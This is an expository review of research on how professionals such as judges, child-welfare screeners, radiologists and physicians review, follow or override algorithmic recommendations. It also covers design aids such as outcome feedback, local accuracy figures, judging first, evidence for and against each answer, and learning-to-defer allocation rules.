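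### A gain among dermatologists

Some experts do become more accurate with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists made significantly more accurate diagnoses when they had a system's predictions and explanations than when they had its predictions alone. The size of the improvement was not clearly related to their experience.

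This might work because, as the title indicates, the system's explanations were somewhat like a dermatologist's, and dermatologists are trained to look at a mole and judge whether the reasons hold up. The laypeople in the study by Xu and colleagues could see that a mole was asymmetrical, but they couldn't judge how much that mattered.

However, every dermatologist worked under both conditions, so practice could account for part of the improvement if the explanations came later. Haag excluded such experiments from the meta-analysis because people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. It is also unclear whether the rise in accuracy that Chanda and colleagues measured came from dermatologists accepting more good advice, catching more errors, or both.

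### What participants could have known

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show someone decided badly only if it gives participants enough information to work out the best decision. Researchers often describe people who follow wrong recommendations as biased or over-trusting, but the paper argues that many experiments can't support this description. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 gave participants enough information.

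The published version, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), uses the example of a person who uses an AI system to decide whether to book a flight. The person must know which actions are available, how the experimenters will score them, and how the information on the screen relates to what will happen. An ideal reasoner could then work out which choice has the highest expected score, and researchers could measure how far real participants fall short of that score. In a blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman argues that researchers often learn little from experiments that rank explanation methods, because these experiments define the task too loosely.

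The objection applies to the car buyers. It was reasonable for them to take agreement between the photographs and the specifications as reassurance, because in ordinary life two assessments that agree are more likely to be right. Agreement meant nothing in this experiment, but the buyers received no feedback, so they had no way to discover that.

A reviewer can have a low resisting rate without having judged badly. If she follows the track-record argument and accepts every recommendation from a system more accurate than she is, her resisting rate is zero. But if she can't tell which recommendations are wrong, she has made no error of judgment, because the explanations may have contained nothing that would have helped her do better.

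Researchers can work out in advance whether explanations help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations right, and some of its explanations are vague. For simplicity, assume the reviewer has no view of her own.

| | Vague, recommendation wrong | Vague, recommendation right | Accuracy if she overrides every vague one |
|---|---|---|---|
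| System A | 20 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 80% |
| System B | 20 of 25 | 25 of 75 | 70% |

With system A, a vague explanation means the recommendation is probably wrong. If the reviewer overrides those recommendations, she gets 60 + 20 = 80 right instead of 75. With system B, a vague explanation also makes an error more likely, because vague explanations are more than twice as common when the recommendation is wrong. But most of them accompany right recommendations, so her best choice is to accept everything, and the explanations can't raise her accuracy above 75 percent.

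If an experiment found no improvement with either system, participants using system A would have missed a chance to do better, provided that they knew or could learn what vagueness meant, but it would be unfair to blame those using system B. Most experiments don't report the best score participants could have attained, so when they find no improvement, it is hard to know whether the explanations contained too little information or people failed to use what was there.

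The distinction matters to a designer who wants to improve explanations, who would have to make system B's explanations more informative but might only need to train system A's users. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to rely on explanations to catch a system's errors. If its doctors override no more of the wrong recommendations with explanations than without them, the hospital needs another safeguard, whatever the cause.

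## What do professionals do when they disagree with a system at work?

Researchers running an experiment know which recommendations are wrong, but at work the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, the defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime, so the judge never learns whether jail was necessary. Anyone who studies real overrides has to account for these missing outcomes.

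### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes two obstacles. One, the *selective labels* problem, is that researchers can observe new offences only among people whom a judge released. The judge may have jailed the other defendants because of something the risk score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo, so researchers can't assume that those defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

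The *omitted payoff* problem is that a judge may have aims other than preventing crime. She may spare a young offender prison even if she thinks he is likely to reoffend.

A randomised trial avoids part of the difficulty. The first one in a real court had a sample of 1,891. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, for some decisions but not others. Both groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would reoffend if released. If the score had helped judges identify them, the group with scores would have had fewer new offences for the same number of people in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, but that their error rates didn't change significantly. The recommendations therefore made little difference overall, but the trial doesn't show whether the 30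 percent of decisions that went against them were good ones.

### Judges who set bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what judges do when they disagree with an algorithm, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommends detention for about 16 percent of defendants. The judges were trained in the scoring system and see every factor it uses, so opacity is hardly a problem here.

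They still overrode it often, in 18 percent of all cases. They jailed 12 percent of the defendants it would have released and released 54 percent of those it would have jailed. Overrides were even more common in Kentucky, where the median judge overruled the default decision about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

Angelova and colleagues measured whether the overrides were any good by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would look skilful simply because she released fewer people. Suppose the algorithm releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a court date or get arrested again (the study counts either as misconduct). Of the 20 it detains, 6 would have done the same. A judge also releases 80, but she detains ten people the algorithm would release and releases ten it would detain. If she chooses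 them at random, she releases an average of three people who would commit misconduct and detains an average of 1.5, so misconduct rises from 12 cases to 13.5. If she knows something useful about the people she swaps, it falls below 12.

The researchers knew how defendants behaved when judges released them, but the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed. They could estimate how those people would have behaved because cases reach judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges are much more lenient than others. For each range of scores, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent, at which everyone's behaviour would be observed. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers often had to extend the line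 only a little.

Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether none or all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is less certain. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

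It may seem implausible that experienced judges could do worse than chance, but a simpler comparison points the same way. About 15.9 percent of the released defendants misbehaved, while the estimate for all defendants, had the judges released everyone, is 14.7 percent. Since the judges released 83 percent, the people they jailed would have misbehaved only about 9 percent of the time. (This last figure is very rough. If the 14.7 is off by one point, the 9 is off by about six.)

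The omitted payoff problem is smaller here than in most courts, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have cared more about violent crime than missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges used

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. This probably wasn't luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half.

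To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into two groups. They used a generous standard, counting a judge as "high-skill" unless she had at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm. Even so, misconduct in the high-skill group was 1.5 points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, compared with 3.5 points higher in the other group.

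Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm uses. The two groups would have done about equally well if they had followed these predicted decisions, but the better judges did better than their predictions and the weaker judges did worse. The difference in performance therefore seems to come from facts that the algorithm ignores.

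Many of those facts are in the report that every judge receives, which includes the defendant's address, details of the charge, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant may be dangerous. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people who had an officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones attached less importance to race and more to mental health, drug use and money.

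These judges usually decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so whatever the better judges knew probably didn't come from observing the defendant.

The weaker judges were also less consistent. After they heard a case in which a defendant already on release was accused of a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The algorithm rated most of the additional detainees as low-risk, and misconduct among those released barely fell.

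Pressure from outside the courtroom also affects whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges are blamed less for a release that an algorithm supported. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) similarly describes judges who consider their own legitimacy when they use risk scores. A decision to follow or override a score may therefore reveal little about whether the judge believes it.

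### Young offenders in Virginia

Sentencing is harder to study than bail because a judge may properly consider much more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score was low, the judge received a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail and prison.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores influenced judges. It compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation of leniency, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency, and one, asked about the tool, replied, "I also don't go to psychics". Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

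Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows which traits were associated with departures from the score. The table converts its estimates to percentages. Each row compares offenders with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, and adjusts for differences between judges.

| Trait | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
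| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The leniency towards young people may be deliberate. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were mostly being merciful rather than misjudging the risk. In the terms used for Dr. Parker's case, this is a disagreement about values, which a more accurate score wouldn't resolve.

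The longer sentences for black offenders are much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for a second risk score, which they built themselves with race among its inputs, so a difference in recorded reoffending doesn't explain the gap. Judges may have responded to facts missing from both scores, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the pattern may reflect bias.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after Virginia introduced it, and found no robust fall in reoffending. They couldn't say whether any single override was right. In 2019 they declined to estimate what the imprisoned offenders would have done if free, because it was too speculative. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), includes a simulation in which judges follow every recommendation. In it, incarceration falls overall but young offenders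 get longer sentences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also suggests slightly more reoffending, assuming that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The selective labels problem makes that assumption doubtful.

The judges may not have lost much by ignoring the tool. When it compared an offender who later reoffended with one who didn't, it ranked the first as riskier only 58 percent of the time. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which just 29 percent of Virginia judges were very familiar with their risk tool.

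### A fault in the child welfare scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns county records on the family into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the worker needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

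For some time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

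Two families might both get a score of 12. The score is correct for one, but the other would have scored 18 if the tool hadn't missed a parent's earlier contacts with the county. The worker sees the same number for both, with no explanation of how the tool reached it. If workers always obeyed the score, or overrode it at random, they would be equally likely to investigate either family. If they investigate one more often than the other, that suggests they noticed something in the call or in the records, which they could also read.

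The fault also gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a measure that didn't depend on the workers' decisions. When a worker declines to investigate, it may remain unknown whether the child was in danger. But the researchers could recalculate the score for every call, whether or not an investigation followed.

A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the tool's intended output. Workers who rejected the faulty scores moved closer to what the repaired tool would have recommended, but that doesn't prove they were right about the child. The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch. A false zero changes a score only if the family has a history, and a worker who opened the file could see that history. An error in how the tool weighed the history would not be visible in the file.

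De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar study from Maryland, where human errors had produced some incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. So people who notice errors in one direction may still miss them in the other.

### Radiologists who stopped engaging

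Case records show what people decided but rarely how. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports observations of radiologists at work in a major American hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one to diagnose breast cancer, one to diagnose lung cancer and one to assess the age of a child's bones.

In all three, the tools made the radiologists less certain. The results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came with no explanation.

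Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly worked the tool's results into their diagnoses. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's claim to their own knowledge until they could reconcile the two or choose between them. This took considerable effort, and the radiologists were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. Both habits can look like a decision about the case. For example, a radiologist who always keeps her own diagnosis appears to be overriding the tool, but she may not have considered its answer.

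The type of task may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can look again at a spot that a tool marks as a possible lung nodule, but may have no particular place to look when a tool estimates the age of a child's bones. This would fit Fok and Weld's theory that people benefit most from outputs they can check. The study only describes how radiologists worked, so it can't establish whether the engaged department made more accurate diagnoses.

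Other hospitals show the same split. In *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025), an ethnography of four hospitals in different countries, a cardiologist uses a system that marks high-risk heart patients in red and advises phoning them that morning. The cardiologist doesn't always do so, and describes the process as negotiating with a "digital colleague". In van Voorst's other case, staff knew they were formally responsible for overseeing a system, but they trusted it naively, didn't understand how it worked and contributed little judgment of their own.

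The cardiologist's negotiation sounds sensible, but it would be hard to tell whether it works. If a patient stays well after a call, either the alert was false or the call prevented a crisis. We can observe what happens without a call only in the patients the cardiologist didn't phone, and the cardiologist chose them because they seemed safe.

### When an override improves the decision

Most of the bail judges overrode the score badly even though they could see every factor behind it, while the call workers saw only a number and often noticed when it was wrong. An explanation of the system seems neither enough to make overrides good nor always necessary. But the comparison is imperfect because the judges had to predict behaviour better than a working score, while the call workers had to improve on a faulty one. The judges might have been good at spotting a score that left out half of a defendant's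 record.

Both groups had private information, or facts the system didn't take into account. Whether such a fact justifies an override depends on how much it adds to the score. Suppose 20 percent of defendants with a certain score go on to misbehave, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. Among these defendants, an officer's warning is twice as common for those who later misbehave as for those who don't. The warning raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is a risk of 33 percent, so the judge should override a recommendation to release. If an out-of-state address is equally common among those who misbehave and those who don't, the risk stays at 20 percent. The algorithm doesn't use the address either, and it may worry her more than the warning does, but it gives her no reason to override.

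She also has to use the fact consistently. A judge who hears about someone else's violent crime and then jails low-risk defendants over her next few shifts has learned nothing new about those defendants. Her decisions now depend partly on the day of the hearing, which adds noise that the algorithm doesn't have.

Like the bail study, other research suggests that many overrides fail this test. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who overruled a system more often than their peers made worse hires. They cite another study in which most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

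A court that wanted to let only its better judges override the system would have trouble identifying them. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict who did well. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges are even less able to tell whether they belong to that group, because they can learn about only one kind of mistake. A judge may hear that a defendant she released committed a crime, but she never hears that one she jailed would have returned to court.

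## What helps a reviewer besides an explanation?

A bail judge hears about only one kind of mistake, so it could help to show her the outcomes of more of the decisions on which she and the system disagreed. Designers can also show a reviewer how accurate the system is on similar cases, have her answer before she sees its recommendation, set out the evidence on both sides, or settle in advance which cases she will decide.

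| Aid | What it gives her in a disputed case | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Experience of when the system was right | Whether this case is like the earlier ones |
| Local reliability figure | The system's accuracy on similar cases | Whether this case is an exception |
| Judging first | A record of her own view, and time to think | How good the system's answer is |
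| Evidence on both sides | Facts for and against each answer | Whether the system weighs those facts well |
| Allocation | A rule for who decides | What the other party would have decided |

### Learning from outcomes

Outcome feedback tells a reviewer the correct answer after she has decided. Experiments rarely provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). Only 10 of the studies included a condition with feedback. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers.

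Berger and colleagues measured synergy as the difference, in standard deviations, between how well a person and a machine did together and how well the better of the two did alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, so the pair did worse. When they had both, the estimate was +0.30, but its 95 percent interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

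This would make sense if people have to learn what an explanation signals. In the earlier example of system A, a vague explanation meant that the recommendation was probably wrong, but a reviewer could learn this only by seeing which recommendations were wrong. The re-analysis shows only a correlation, however, because none of the 74 studies varied whether participants got feedback. Only 24 of the 370 results come from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Studies that give feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies.

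Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did assign feedback at random, but they measured how far people relied on an AI system rather than synergy. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions, then either discussed five of them with a language model or saw only its answer. The model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and was about 95 percent sure of. The table shows how often students who talked with the model gave up that answer.

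| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the students couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance). Feedback protected them from the bad one. But it also seems to have made the good one more dangerous on the one question it got wrong, because the students had learned how often it was right but not when. Dr. Parker would be in the same position if PE-TER had advised her well for five years and then made a mistake about this patient.

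### Physicians and a false label

Patients are harder to learn from than reasoning questions, because some recover without treatment and others don't recover with it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

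The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment it worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it didn't work for anyone. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
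| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for each group | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so at these treatment rates about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups. The physicians' choices could not have misled them this way in the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did.

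The ratings near 70 may come partly from a misunderstanding. Since 70 percent of treated patients recovered, some physicians may have reported that figure instead of the difference the drug made. But this wouldn't explain why they rated the drug lower for the other group.

Vinas and colleagues did not include a group without AI labels, so the experiments can't show that physicians trust an AI label more than any other. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, so it was reasonable to give the label some credit at first, but after 60 outcomes they should have given it much less. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt, yet these physicians got prompt feedback and still didn't learn. In a real hospital, the outcome may take months to appear.

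### Accuracy on similar cases

A hospital can count the system's past errors by type of case and show doctors the relevant figure next to each recommendation, so that doctors don't each have to work out where the system fails.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a display of a model's accuracy for different groups of people. The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, and most had help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. To find where the model failed, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which of the model's answers were wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display gave the model's accuracy for the group that included the person being judged.

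| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and they got just one or two more answers right out of 40. All participants learned the right answer after every case, so the figures might help less in a workplace without feedback.

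*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to medicine. Hospitals usually tell doctors a system's overall accuracy. In the experiment, showing people that figure didn't improve their decisions, but showing them accuracy on similar past cases did. Giving doctors this local figure therefore seems reasonable, although an ordinary confidence score helped at least as much in the experiment. The paper also describes the local figure as especially valuable when the system is wrong but confident, which the original results do little to support. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions in the main task so that the figure on the screen was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw either the local figure or the confidence score followed the wrong predictions less often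 when the figure was low, but more often when it was high. The local figure misled people slightly less than the confidence score did, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

A good confidence score can matter more than accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested one assistant that was right only 55 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone, but was nearly always more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. A person who followed it when it was confident and otherwise used her own judgment, which is also right 55 percent of the time, would be right in about 80 percent of cases (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55). If she always followed an assistant that was right 66 percent of the time but equally confident about everything, she would be right in only 66 percent of cases.

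Seeing a model's probabilities doesn't help people with every task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from a language model that was right on 60 percent of them. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5 percent right, and people who also saw its probability for each option did no better, at 47.0 percent. A written explanation raised the score to 72.5 percent, and raised the share of the model's errors that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. Each group had only 20 people, but the result fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a reader can check a logical argument step by step.

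Dr. Parker can't check PE-TER's recommendation that way, so a local figure for patients with kidney disease and past bleeding would be more useful to her.

### Answering before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer may glance at a reliability figure and accept the recommendation anyway. *Cognitive forcing functions* are features of a display or procedure that make her think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do the same job. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions that Buçinca and colleagues tried with AI recommendations in 2021. In one, people saw the recommendation only if they asked for it. In another, they had to answer before they saw it, and in a third they had to wait 30 seconds.

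People followed fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But overall accuracy didn't improve, so they presumably rejected more of the right ones too. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people also often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who judged first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In the skin-condition study by Xu and colleagues, average accuracy was the same whether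 people judged before or after seeing the AI's advice.

People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Cohen and colleagues asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles before seeing an AI system's answers. They were told the system was right about 76 percent of the time. They solved 37 percent of the puzzles on their own and only 50 percent after seeing the system's answers. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting answer from the system fell by about 42 percent. Since everyone answered first, the study doesn't show whether committing to an answer made people less willing to change it.

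A 30-second delay on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's time, most of it probably spent on scans where she and the system agree. The delay also gives her no new information about the case, so forcing her to wait helps only if she already knows enough to spot the error.

Recording a reviewer's own answer before she sees the system's is also useful, even if judging first doesn't improve her decision. Without that record, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the system or gave in to it, so the hospital can't count disagreements or work out who tends to be right in them.

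### The case for and against each answer

In all these designs, the reviewer still faces one recommendation to accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that a system could instead rule out unlikely options and give the reviewer the evidence for and against any option she wants to consider, without recommending one. Miller calls this *evaluative AI*. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies this approach to skin cancer diagnoses.

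One way to sort the evidence uses the likelihood ratio from the earlier X-ray example. The *weight of evidence* that a fact *x* gives to an answer *h* is

log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative weight counts against it. In the bail example, a pretrial officer's warning was twice as common among defendants who later misbehaved, so its weight is log 2, or about +0.7. The out-of-state address was equally common in both groups, so its weight is zero. Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent within each group. Otherwise the reviewer counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the X-ray.

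Le and colleagues tested these displays with 302 people who classified 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. The model was wrong about six of the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer and the evidence on that answer | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, with its answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence on all three prices, with its answer hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% |

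People who saw the evidence on all three prices were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones than people who saw its answer, and they took no longer. They agreed with the model 22 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for the other group.

Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the system is right. Replacing the model's answer with evidence on every option lowered agreement with the model by 6.6 points when it was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, and every avoided error became a correct answer, the change would raise accuracy only for systems that are right less than about 76 percent of the time. The evidence can also mislead reviewers. For one expensive house, it strongly favoured "medium", and everyone who saw it chose that option.

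Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people see evidence for and against. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median. They were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. People who could open the evidence by clicking a button scored 0.230, people with no help scored 0.200, and people who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.173. The differences in score weren't statistically significant, but the people with buttons took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the other two groups. Only 63 percent of them opened all the evidence every time.

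The buttons may have been part of the problem, since Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start. But another of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence at once and scored 0.185, no better than people who saw only the estimate. Removing a recommendation also removes information, which leaves the reviewer worse off if the system is usually right when the two disagree.

In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi describes a more adversarial version, in which the system presents persuasive arguments for two opposing diagnoses. In a pilot, 16 surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays, then saw two image maps, one supporting each answer, and could revise their diagnosis. Fregosi calls the early results encouraging. However, if the system can produce a good argument for either diagnosis, the arguments don't help the reviewer tell which is right unless one is visibly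 weaker.

Miller's proposal may suit Dr. Parker better than someone guessing incomes. Her assessment matches PE-TER's on the clot but differs on which risk is worse. If PE-TER listed the points for and against the full dose, a short course and monitoring, she could go through them with the patient.

### Deciding in advance who decides

Another approach is to give each case to one party. In *learning to defer*, a system decides some cases itself and hands the others to a person. (Here the system defers to the reviewer, not the other way round.) Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the system is right about a case with features *x*, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer is. The system should hand over the case when

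*h*(*x*) − *s*(*x*) > *c*,

where *c* is the gain in accuracy that the hospital requires in return for her time. To estimate both chances, developers need past cases with known answers and the reviewer's own judgments of them.

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans of each of three kinds, and for simplicity *c* is zero.

| Kind of scan | System right | Reviewer right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
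| Clear | 97 | 90 | System |
| Blurred | 65 | 55 | System |
| Scars from old surgery | 85 | 95 | Reviewer |

The system alone gets 247 of the 300 scans right, and the reviewer alone gets 240. With the rule, together they get 97 + 65 + 95 = 257. A simpler rule would hand over any scan on which the system is less than 80 percent confident. Even if the system's confidence matched its accuracy, the reviewer would then receive the blurred scans, where she does worse than the system, and the system would keep the scarred ones, where she does better. The total would be 97 + 55 + 85 = 237, fewer than either gets alone. Low confidence is therefore a reason to hand over a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better on it.

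The simpler rule can still work when the system is much better than the person. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to another set of visual puzzles. People solved about 25 percent of these without help. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the probabilities it gave its top two answers were far apart, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the participants, who had seen the same probabilities. The whole gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and the rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the participants had. The researchers calculated this afterwards from 20 people's answers and didn't test the rule in a trial, so the result only shows what such a rule might achieve.

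Allocation removes some disagreements because only one party gives an opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system alone would assess the 950 who don't have both kidney disease and past bleeding. If the reviewer assessed them too, she would disagree with the system 208 times, and the system would be right in 184 of those cases. Allocation avoids those 184 disagreements, but it also prevents the other 24, in which she would have caught a mistake.

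When the system is confidently wrong about a case, it tends to keep it instead of passing it to the reviewer, just as a reliability display tends to show a misleadingly high figure for such cases. The estimate of the reviewer's accuracy can also go out of date, particularly if she loses skill with the kinds of case she no longer sees. A hospital could guard against both problems by sending her a random sample of the cases the system would keep.

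Learning the rule also requires correct answers. For a scan, later tests may provide them. But the right treatment for Dr. Parker's patient depends partly on how much the patient fears another bleed, which the outcomes of past patients can't show.

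## What do law and liability ask of the person who disagrees?

The law limits the rules a hospital can set for disagreements. It affects what a reviewer can find out about a recommendation, whether she may override it, and what she risks if she does.

### Checking the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a good deal of software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, as long as it meets four criteria:

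- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

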